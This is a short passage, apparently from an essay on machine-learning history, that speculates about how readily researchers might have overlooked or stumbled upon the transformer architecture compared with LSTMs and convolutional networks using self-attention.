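The argument is strongest for plain LSTMs, where the compute multiple grows quickly. In the version with 2017 attention, a rough first transformer might do no better than a well-tuned LSTM with attention, so people could overlook it for longer. They would also lose less by overlooking it, and they would need few changes to reach the transformer. A researcher who shrank the windows of a convolutional network with self-attention, to test whether it needed them, could arrive at the transformer by accident.
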